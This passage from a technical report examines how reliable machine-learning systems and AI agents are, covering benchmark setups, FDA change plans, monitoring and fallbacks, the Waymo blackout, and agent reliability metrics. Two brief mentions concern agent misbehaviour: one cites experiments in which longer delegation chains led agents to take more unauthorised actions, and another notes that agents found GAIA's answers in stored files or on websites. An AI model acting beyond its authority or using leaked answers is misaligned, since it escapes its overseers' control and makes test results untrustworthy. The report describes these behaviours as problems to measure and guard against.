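OpenAI had investigated the difference in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified two causes. The standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

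OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of a later model support the explanation. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted setup. In the standard setup, the model did better with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which are kept for the next move.

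According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defends the standard setup as the fairer comparison because no developer's special settings affect it. OpenAI argues that a test should match the way people use its models. The standard setup is useful for showing how well a model decides what to write down when it will forget everything else. But a company choosing an agent should pay more attention to the setup that resembles its own software, because an agent that learns through its context loses whatever the software discards.

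Comparisons over time must also use the same setup. In the standard setup, OpenAI's best score on ARC Prize's list rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November, which is very fast progress. The list also includes a 99.95% score for September, but that evidently comes from the adapted setup, so comparing it with July's 7.8% would exaggerate the improvement.

The comparison with people needs care because the human baseline excludes those who gave up. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score about 48%. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had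 expected even successful models to need much more exploration than people.

The games' fixed rules and definite goals make them much tidier than most work. The agent also starts from nothing, whereas a flexibility requirement usually concerns a system that worked well until conditions changed. A closer test would let the agent master a game, then change one rule without warning and count the actions the agent needs to recover. Restoring the original rule afterwards would show whether the agent had forgotten how to play by it.

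### Approving changes before they happen

A flexible system is difficult to regulate because the product people use may no longer be the one the regulator examined. A significant change to a medical device in the United States normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For software that improves with new data, this could mean applying again for every round of retraining.

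The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their likely effects. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a change outside the plan may still need a new application. The FDA's guidance is not legally binding.

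Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, is an early example of a device whose manufacturer used a change control plan to provide for later modifications. The FDA's *AI/ML-Based Software as a Medical Device Action Plan* (2021) drew attention to it partly for this reason. The software helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart by guiding how they hold and move the probe. In one of the studies behind the authorisation, eight nurses without expertise in ultrasound used it on patients, and five cardiologists assessed the quality of the images.

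Suppose the manufacturer of software that detects eye disease wants to retrain its model whenever hospitals adopt a new type of camera. Its plan for updating the model could allow retraining on images from new cameras but forbid adding new diseases. The plan could require the updated model to detect at least 90% of diseased eyes with the new camera. To limit forgetting, it could also require evidence that the share detected with each old camera has fallen by no more than 2 percentage points.

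Whether the manufacturer can demonstrate this depends on how many individual answers change. Suppose it tests both versions on 500 diseased eyes photographed with an old camera. If the update breaks 10 correct answers and fixes 10 wrong ones, the measured loss is zero and its standard error is √20/500, or 0.9 points. The 95% upper bound on the loss is 1.645 × 0.9, or about 1.5 points, and the update passes. If it breaks 25 answers and fixes 25, the measured loss is still zero but the upper bound is 2.3 points, and the update fails. An update that changes more answers therefore needs a larger test to rule out an unacceptable loss.

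The plan also has to specify which version each update is compared with. If each update could lose up to 2 points against the one before, ten updates could lose 20 points without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the version the FDA originally authorised would prevent this. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unacceptable update will pass by luck. If each such update has a 5% chance of passing, a manufacturer that tries ten has about a 40% chance of at least one passing. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test images for each.

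Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) suggests that such plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. They work best for changes the manufacturer can foresee, such as a new camera model. The manufacturer could not predict a new disease that alters the appearance of the retina, and responding to it might require a change that no plan had allowed for.

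### Whether flexibility is a separate requirement

Some engineers would say that flexibility adds nothing to the list of requirements, and the definitions that Habibullah and colleagues collected give them considerable support. In these definitions, maintainability is the ease with which people can modify a system to correct faults, improve its performance or "adapt to a changed environment". Retrainability, the ability to run the training process again on new data, covers the most common kind of adjustment. Some of the practitioners the researchers interviewed also considered flexibility less important for systems with machine learning, though others disagreed.

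The remaining cases look like robustness over a longer period. Suppose a car company retrains its pedestrian detectors every month, and they detect at least 93% of pedestrians throughout a year of changing weather. A customer who sees only the annual figures could reasonably call the fleet robust, and may not care whether the detectors had to change.

Maintainability concerns how easily people can change a system, not how much the change improves it. A network that has lost plasticity may take only a single command to retrain and still learn little from the new data. An agent that works out an unfamiliar game improves a great deal without any maintenance.

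Treating flexibility as long-term robustness hides the period when performance is low. If the fleet's detectors found only 60% of pedestrians in the first week of fog and 94% afterwards, the average over a foggy month could still look tolerable, even though people who crossed the road in the first week were in much more danger than that average suggests. If engineers measure the initial loss and the later gain separately, they can see this danger and judge whether to look for a more robust detector or a faster way to collect labels.

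The objection is therefore right about classification, but the measurement is still needed. An organisation can file the requirement under maintainability if its engineers will look for it there. The requirement still has to specify the change in conditions, the performance to regain, the data and time allowed, and how much of its earlier performance the system may lose in the process.

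## How a system detects failure and recovers

A system can't regain lost performance until a person or a monitoring program notices the loss. Resilience, the ability to withstand, detect and recover from a disturbance, therefore depends on more than the learned component. According to Delseny and colleagues, a robust component keeps working at first as conditions move away from those it was built for. As conditions move further, the component begins to fail, but other parts of the system stop its failures from reaching users until those protections fail too.

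A good component can also be part of a fragile system. *Coordination-aware assurance for end-to-end machine learning systems* (Truong, 2022) gives the example of a service that classifies the parts of a building design. Its model may be accurate, but customers won't find the service reliable unless the results arrive on time, which depends on the computers that run it and the software that prepares the data.

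Recovery usually has four stages. Suppose the accuracy of the invoice assistant from the earlier examples falls from 95% to 70% when suppliers adopt a new invoice format. The company has to notice the errors, hold payments to limit the damage, switch to typing the figures in by hand, and retrain and test the assistant before using it again.

A simple measure of resilience adds up the performance lost on each day until the system recovers:

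D = Σ (a₀ − aₜ),

where a₀ is normal accuracy and aₜ is accuracy on day t. A drop of 25 points that the company repairs in 15 days costs 375 point-days, or 3,750 extra misread fields. A drop of 10 points that nobody notices for 60 days costs 600 point-days, or 6,000 misread fields. The smaller fault does more harm because it lasts four times as long.

A fallback reduces the system's loss even if the component takes just as long to repair. If staff start checking every invoice after three days, and 93% of the fields that reach the accounts are then correct, the system's loss from the 25-point drop is 3 × 25 + 12 × 2, or 99 point-days, while the assistant's own loss is still 375.

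The total can hide a short, severe failure. A car whose emergency braking stops working completely for one day loses at most 100 point-days, yet that day may be far more dangerous than two months of slightly worse accounting. A requirement should therefore also limit the size and duration of the drop.

### Noticing that something is wrong

The most direct way to notice a drop in accuracy is to check a random sample by hand. Suppose staff check 100 of the assistant's fields every day and investigate if they find 11 or more errors. At the normal error rate of 5%, they will have a false alarm about once every three months. On the first day of a drop, they will almost certainly notice one of 25 points and have a 90% chance of noticing one of 10 points.

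A 10-point drop could last 60 days if nobody was checking or if it affected only a few invoices. If one of 20 equally large suppliers changes its format and accuracy falls by 10 points only on that supplier's invoices, the overall error rate rises from 5% to just 5.5%. The alarm then goes off on about 2% of days instead of 1%, which nobody would notice. To detect the drop, the company would have to track errors for each supplier separately.

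Checking by hand is slow and expensive, so engineers also look for drift, a distribution shift that develops while a system is in use. Delseny and colleagues describe a monitor that measures how much recent inputs and outputs differ from those seen in training and raises an alert when the difference passes a threshold. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared several such methods on images. The best method overall compared a trained classifier's outputs on the images instead of the images themselves.

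Drift monitors don't need labels, but they can produce many false alarms. If a monitor tests 30 independent features every day, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, it will raise at least one false alarm on about 26% of days. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real drift. Some real drift is harmless, such as a supplier's new logo that changes every image without affecting any readings. Monitors can also miss harmful changes, because a change in tax rules could make the assistant's answers wrong even though the invoices look the same.

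Other monitors judge each input separately, which matters if a single unfamiliar input could cause an accident. They might look for unusual patterns of activity inside the network. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues warned that such monitors were still a research topic and not guaranteed to be reliable. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for them, supports the warning. ASH, one of the better methods for ImageNet classifiers, rated an unfamiliar photograph as stranger than a familiar one about 96% of the time when the two kinds were clearly different, but only 78% of the time when they were similar. Chance would give 50%.

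Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the familiar ones. It will flag 90 unfamiliar images and 495 familiar ones, so about 85% of its alarms will be false. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm only makes a car slow down slightly, but not if it makes the car stop on a motorway.

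A model can also abstain when its confidence is low. Suppose the assistant misreads 50 of 1,000 fields, and the company sends the 100 least confident readings to staff. If 35 of the errors are among them, the error rate on the remaining 900 falls from 5% to 1.7%. This works only if confidence is a good guide to correctness, and for language models it often isn't. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 models on questions they should have declined, such as those with no known answer or missing essential information. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining, on average. Newer models may do better, but a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be better at abstaining when it should.

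### Limiting the damage and falling back

Once the company suspects a fault, it should first prevent actions that it can't reverse. Restoring last week's version of the invoice assistant takes minutes but doesn't bring back a payment. This is a particular problem with agents that keep information between tasks. Pan and colleagues point out that such an agent's later behaviour depends on its stored task lists, permissions and passwords, and on what it has already done in the outside world. They recommend recording where each stored item came from and whether it can be recovered. They also want separate software, which the agent can't override, to enforce limits on the agent's authority.

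The system then needs another way to do the work. Delseny and colleagues describe a design that pairs a neural network controlling a machine with a simpler controller, which performs less well but which engineers can verify much more thoroughly. A separate program watches for errors and switches to the simpler controller when it detects one. A suitable backup can be hard to find, because developers tend to use machine learning where nothing simpler works as well.

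A system that detects a failure can switch to a degraded mode, in which it does less. A car with a doubtful camera can drive more slowly or pull over. Engineers call the stable state that an automated car should reach when it can't continue its trip a minimal risk condition. Stopping is safe in a car park but can be dangerous at a junction that an ambulance needs to cross. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry standard's definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum level of safety. In his view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not arguably doesn't qualify for the higher level of automation that its manufacturer may claim.

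As a last resort, many systems hand over to a person, which works only if enough people are available. Suppose 20 people can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. They can keep up with 30 requests a minute, but if the rate rises to 50, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes seven and a half minutes to reach a person. When the rate returns to 30, clearing the queue takes another half hour.

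### When the backups fail together

Engineers often protect against failure by running two or more components side by side. With two, the system can detect a disagreement and move to a safe state, and with three it can follow the majority and keep working. If two components each fail on 1% of demands and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of demands. But if the second fails in 60% of the cases where the first does, both fail on 0.6%, which is 60 times as often.

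In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence by having students at two universities separately write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers then ran every program on a million random test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and on two cases eight programs failed at once. The programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

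Language models share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

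This 60% is the chance that the two wrong answers match, whereas the 60% in the calculation above was the chance that the second component fails when the first does. In 10,000 demands, the first component fails 100 times and the second fails on 60 of the same demands. If their wrong answers match in 60% of those cases, 36 of the first component's 100 failures produce no disagreement for the system to detect. If the components failed independently, at most one would.

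Making the components less alike can help, but each difference protects against only some faults. According to Delseny and colleagues, separate training data guard against corrupted data, and different kinds of model guard against the weaknesses of one kind. They add that it is hard to establish how well these differences prevent shared failures. Adding agents can also create new failures. Pan and colleagues cite experiments from 2026 in which longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions in some systems, even where the agents completed more tasks.

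### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo runs a large fleet of driverless taxis there. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. These remote assistants don't drive the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they respond to the car's requests and that its software can reject their advice.

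In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The timeline below combines the filing with the mayor's text messages to the company, which the *San Francisco Chronicle* obtained and Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reprinted.

| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First traffic lights go dark; the cars have no notable difficulty for several hours |
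| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor tells Waymo that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo tells the mayor that the reported locations are clear |
| Next day | Service resumes except where the power is still out |

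The filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA (2026), the county transport authority, both reported more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but the figure is for stops, and some cars stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco noted. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo's staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. Waymo cautioned that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops.

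The stops total at least 53 hours (1,593 × 2 minutes). The true figure is probably much higher, but nobody outside the company can calculate it because Waymo declined to tell city officials how long its cars had obstructed traffic. SFCTA reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

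Of the four properties, robustness held up best, at least in the driving software, since the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. That count doesn't show how many of those crossings needed a person's help, or how often cars need help on a normal day, so the loss of performance is unknown.

The service as a whole was not reliable during the power cut. Waymo designs its cars to handle dark traffic lights, so they were meant to operate in these conditions. A car that waited at a junction for an answer was following its design, but the service still failed if that car blocked an ambulance.

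Consistency was poor too. One car might cross a dark junction while another stopped to request guidance, and the second car's wait depended on how many others were doing so at the same time. Flexibility was weak on the night but improved after the power cut, when Waymo introduced a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that cars in such a region no longer need to request guidance about dark lights.

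The handover to people became overloaded. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is enough when cars need help at different times for different reasons, but the fleet was in effect hundreds of copies of the same component, and the power cut left many cars needing help at once. Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays worse, since some stranded taxis were blocking others and needed freeing in the right order. The hotline for emergency services, another fallback that relied on people, was also overloaded.

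Waymo was also slow to notice the problem. Individual cars had recognised dark traffic lights since noon, but the company did not add an automatic alert for a surge in requests until after the incident. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend the service after the surge began. Part of that delay was deliberate, because its policy was to let passengers finish their trips.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars would not have caused traffic jams if they had been free to proceed without asking. He is probably right about the jams, and Waymo's update gives the cars some of that freedom. Whether this is safe depends on how often the remote assistants would have told a car to wait, and Waymo's account does not include that figure. But relying on remote help is also dangerous because, as Smith points out, the cars could not have received any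 if the power cut had also brought down the wireless networks.

Later disturbances tested other parts of the system. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Marking a blackout on the map would not have helped in that case. When floods hit the city in November, Waymo reduced its fleet before the storm and paused the service at about 11 am, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) in The Machine Record, an incident registry. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down.

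## Whether the four properties rise and fall together

The San Francisco power cut disrupted the cars' driving software less than the taxi service that depended on it. Measuring each of the four properties separately takes repeated runs, altered inputs and new conditions. If the properties normally improved together, a buyer could measure whichever was easiest to measure and assume the rest.

Rabanser and colleagues tested this idea on agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents answered 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing the web and reading files, and handled the 26 verified airline tasks from *τ-bench*. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each task, changed the format of its data, and made each tool call fail with probability 0.2.

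They use "reliability" as a general term for four dimensions that recur in the standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and railways: consistency, robustness, predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. They do not measure flexibility. They also do not estimate the classical probability of working without failure, because nobody has agreed on an operational profile for agents. Pan and colleagues add recoverability and governability for agents that keep memories or act on outside systems.

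| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Types of action | Whether runs use a similar mix of actions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in a similar order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
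| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with renamed fields and new data formats |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
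| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations were when they occurred |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because a high average could hide rare but severe failures.

### How the consistency score works

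If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)²,

and its overall outcome consistency is the mean of C over all tasks. At p = 0.5 the score is 0, and at p = 0.9 it is 0.8², or 0.64. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails.

An earlier preprint used a faulty formula. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, the formula gave zero to every task on which the five runs did not all succeed or all fail. Four successes out of five therefore scored the same as three. The conference version gives them 0.36 and 0.04 respectively.

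An agent tested with five runs still looks more consistent than it is. The testers have to estimate p from the observed success rate, which raises the expected score by 4p(1 − p)/5. An agent that succeeds half the time at random scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because its five runs sometimes agree by luck.

The score also depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of it. If an agent's average success rate is A, its outcome consistency is at least (2A − 1)². This minimum is zero at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%. It is also high for agents that usually fail, at 0.64 for 10% accuracy. Consistency scores are therefore most informative when comparing agents with similar accuracy.

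### What improved with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability rose much less than accuracy over two years of releases. The dashboard's lowest-ranked and highest-ranked agents, averaged over the two benchmarks, show which parts of the score changed:

| | Lowest-ranked agent | Highest-ranked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 |
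| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference in overall reliability, partly because of how it is measured. The dashboard's predictability figure equals the Brier score, and an agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Such an agent would seem to become more predictable just by getting more answers right. This is a good reason to keep the metrics separate, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) advises.

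Across all 15 agents, accuracy has a correlation of 0.93 with predictability, 0.54 with consistency and 0.31 with robustness, based on the dashboard's rounded scores. Consistency and robustness have a correlation of only 0.18, and with so few agents the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. The two may be moderately linked, but a buyer has no grounds in these data for using one to predict the other.

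A single score can be misleading. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) have the same outcome consistency, 0.84, because the first consistently fails most tasks while the second consistently completes most of them.

Robustness scores have the same weakness, because they are ratios of accuracy under altered conditions to normal accuracy. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a robustness of 0.98 for this small 2024 model on the airline tasks, where its normal accuracy is 20.5%. GPT-5.5 has a robustness of 0.97 and an accuracy of 79.5%. Under the altered conditions, Claude 3 Haiku would complete about 20% of tasks and GPT-5.5 about 77%.

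Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents used similar types of action in each run but in different orders, and they suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. This explanation is plausible, but the consistency formula may also contribute to the pattern, since a small model that fails most tasks gets a high score for failing them repeatedly.

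Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. Rewording reduced accuracy more, with agents keeping between 76% and 96%. The rewordings imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences.

The fault test was milder than its failure rate of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent therefore receives an error on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.1%, of calls. An agent that makes ten calls has about a one in five chance of encountering any error. The high scores show that agents can tolerate occasional faults, but are weak evidence of how agents would handle a long outage.

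### How far the results carry

Two benchmarks cover only a narrow range of what agents do, and an agent's profile can differ considerably between them. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists the model's consistency as 0.84 on the airline tasks but 0.61 on GAIA. There are also only 26 airline tasks, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 8 points if the agent either always succeeds or always fails on most of them.

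Accuracy can improve more than consistency from one model to the next. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* page lists that model's accuracy on the airline tasks as 60.3% and its consistency as 0.80. Its successor, GPT-5.5, gained 19 points of accuracy on those tasks but only 0.04 of consistency. On GAIA, the researchers found GPT-5.5 no more reliable overall than GPT-5.2.

Rabanser and colleagues used only one agent setup (the software that connects the model to its tools) for each benchmark. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the choice of setup matters. It compared two setups, SimpleAgent and OpenHands, with a single request to the model, using six models and five trials per task. Of 102 combinations of model and task, SimpleAgent increased the number of successful trials in 41 and reduced it in 12, while OpenHands increased it in 31 and reduced it in 18. With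 so few trials per task, some of these changes are surely due to chance, but the same model clearly does not have one fixed level of consistency.

The language model GPT-4o judged the safety violations, so its mistakes affect those scores. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the setting that gives the best accuracy. Before the final version, they discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers in a stored file or on public websites, and they blocked these routes. Such leaks can easily make a test of agents measure something other than what it was designed to measure.

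### Results from newer models

Later studies have repeated parts of this work. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran 50 tasks repeatedly under identical conditions and found that results varied on 18% of tasks for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent. *OpenGameEval* (2026) tests agents on programming inside a game engine. Their success rate was about 31 percentage points lower when all five attempts at a task had to succeed than when at least one did.

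The agent with the highest average score may not be the most consistent. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models five times on each of 100 difficult programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 67.3%, against 63.7% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, while Claude did so on nine. The average includes partial credit, so a company that can use a nearly finished program might still prefer Claude.

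Accuracy is good enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but it is a poor way to choose between two models with similar accuracy. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than twenty language models on several wordings of each question and counted the questions that each model answered correctly every time. Ranking the models by this count gave nearly the same order as ranking them by ordinary accuracy. But among 164 pairs of models whose accuracy differed by 3 points or less, the more accurate model had the lower count in 24% of cases.

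Some changes to a model also affect accuracy and consistency by very different amounts. When Faghih and colleagues turned on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models for a general knowledge test, average accuracy fell by 3 points, but the share of questions that the models answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points.

Even two measures of consistency can give different results. When Qwen3 8B answered each question in one set twice, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time if the wording stayed the same, and 17.2% of the time if it changed. Repeating a prompt is easier than rewording it, but testers who only repeat prompts will usually overestimate how consistent a system is for real users.

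Larger models aren't reliably less sensitive to reworded prompts. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared ten open models on five benchmarks. The correlation between model size and this sensitivity ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, depending on the benchmark.

### Whether capability makes the other measurements unnecessary

A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can honestly claim complete confidence. Some people therefore object that reliability need not be measured separately, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would be reliable, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. As long as agents make mistakes, those with the same accuracy can still differ in whether anyone can tell in advance which tasks they will fail.

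In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents working unsupervised, where mistakes have serious consequences, would have to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate for the problem to disappear. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach this. They concede that agents would reach perfect reliability in three years if the current trend continued in a straight line, but they expect slower progress because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

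The objection is strongest for consistency. A system with 99% accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96 under the formula. *Same Question, Different Answers* also found that the gap between how many questions a model can answer in at least one wording and how many it answers in every wording tends to be widest for mid-performing models and narrower for the strongest ones. Agents have improved quickly in 2026, so inconsistency on today's benchmark tasks may well become a minor problem.

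The objection is much weaker for robustness and flexibility. If a system is 100% accurate under normal conditions, its performance can still fall by any amount when conditions change, and it can take any length of time to recover. The objection works for these properties only if "capable" already means capable in the new conditions, which an engineer would have to test.

### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

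Corso et al. (2023) had asked the same question about simpler models in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, a study of more than 500 image classifiers. The classifiers identified animals in photographs from automatic cameras, land use in satellite pictures, and cancer in tissue samples. The researchers measured accuracy on familiar data, accuracy under distribution shift, resistance to attacks, calibration, and the ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. They found very little correlation between any two of these measures.

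Yet some techniques improved all five. The most effective were pretraining, which means starting from a large model already trained on other data, and combining several different models. These findings are compatible because the researchers adjusted the correlations for the technique used. Suppose pretraining raises both calibration and resistance to attacks, but the two vary independently among models with the same pretraining. The adjusted correlation would be close to zero, even though adopting pretraining would improve both. The study is therefore good evidence against using one score to predict another among similarly trained models, but it doesn't show that developers have to sacrifice one property to improve another.

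Tran and colleagues reached a similar result with Plex (2022), a set of extensions to large pretrained models for images and text. They counted adaptation as part of reliability, alongside robust performance on new data and good estimates of uncertainty. Their adaptation tests included learning from a few labelled examples, which this report counts as flexibility. Plex improved results across ten types of task, so the same model can become both more robust and more flexible. Both studies predate today's agents and are weak evidence about current systems, but they show why a correlation between models isn't enough to determine whether two properties conflict.

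### Robustness against accuracy

The best-known conflict is between ordinary accuracy and resistance to attacks. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) proves that this conflict is unavoidable for one kind of artificial data. Each input has one strong feature, which indicates the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak features. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but a classifier that averages them is more than 99% accurate.

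An attacker who can change every feature slightly can make all the weak features point to the wrong label, but can't reverse the strong feature because it is too large. The strong and weak features then disagree on 95% of attacked inputs, and the strong feature is right. They also disagree on 5% of ordinary inputs, where the weak features are right, and the classifier can't distinguish these disagreements from the ones caused by an attack.

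Suppose it makes mistakes on a share δ of ordinary inputs. It can follow the strong feature in at most δ/0.05 of the disagreements, so its accuracy under attack is at most

0.95 × δ/0.05 = 19δ.

A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs can therefore be right on at most 19% of attacked inputs. One that uses only the strong feature is right on 95% of both ordinary and attacked inputs. The 19% limit holds for any training method because it follows from the data and the size of the attack.

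Hongyang Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided the error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = ordinary error + share of inputs that are right until attacked.

The leading CIFAR-10 model on *RobustBench* is 93.6% accurate on unchanged images and 75.3% accurate under attack. Its 24.7% error under attack consists of 6.4% ordinary error and 18.3% correct answers that an attack could overturn. A training method called TRADES is designed to reduce a proven upper bound on the sum of these two kinds of error. It rewards correct answers and penalises answers that change under attack. A heavier penalty usually makes the model more robust but less accurate on unchanged images.

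The equation alone doesn't require a conflict, since both parts could be zero. The definitions imply only that accuracy under the worst change can't exceed ordinary accuracy, provided the perturbation set includes the unchanged image. Whether reducing one part increases the other depends on the data and the training method.

Real images may not resemble the artificial data. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that the distances between differently labelled images in common collections were more than twice the size of the usual attacks. Attacks of that size therefore could not make images from two classes identical, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images must exist. This doesn't show that anyone can train it from a limited set of examples, or that it would work on new images.

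For such images, the conflict looks like a limitation of present methods, and it seems to be shrinking. On clean images, the attack-trained network in *PRBench* was 11 points less accurate than the ordinary one, while the top network in *RobustBench* is only about one point less accurate than that same ordinary network. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in other ways. For natural changes, such as new photographs, accuracy and robustness usually rise together.

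### Learning new conditions and keeping old skills

Adapting to new conditions often damages older skills, but this too mostly reflects the training method. The network that lost the ability to recognise earlier handwritten digits had enough capacity for all ten, since it recognised them well when trained on them together.

The conflict is unavoidable when old and new conditions require different answers to the same input. Suppose the invoice assistant has learned to read 03/04 as 3 April, and a new supplier writes 03/04 to mean 4 March. If nothing else on the invoice identifies the supplier, no assistant can read both dates correctly. Showing the assistant the supplier's name removes the conflict without requiring a better training method.

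Robustness and flexibility can also appear to conflict because the more robust system has less performance to regain, as with the two detectors in fog. Comparing the performance each detector reaches after training avoids this false impression.

### Consistency against variety and improvement

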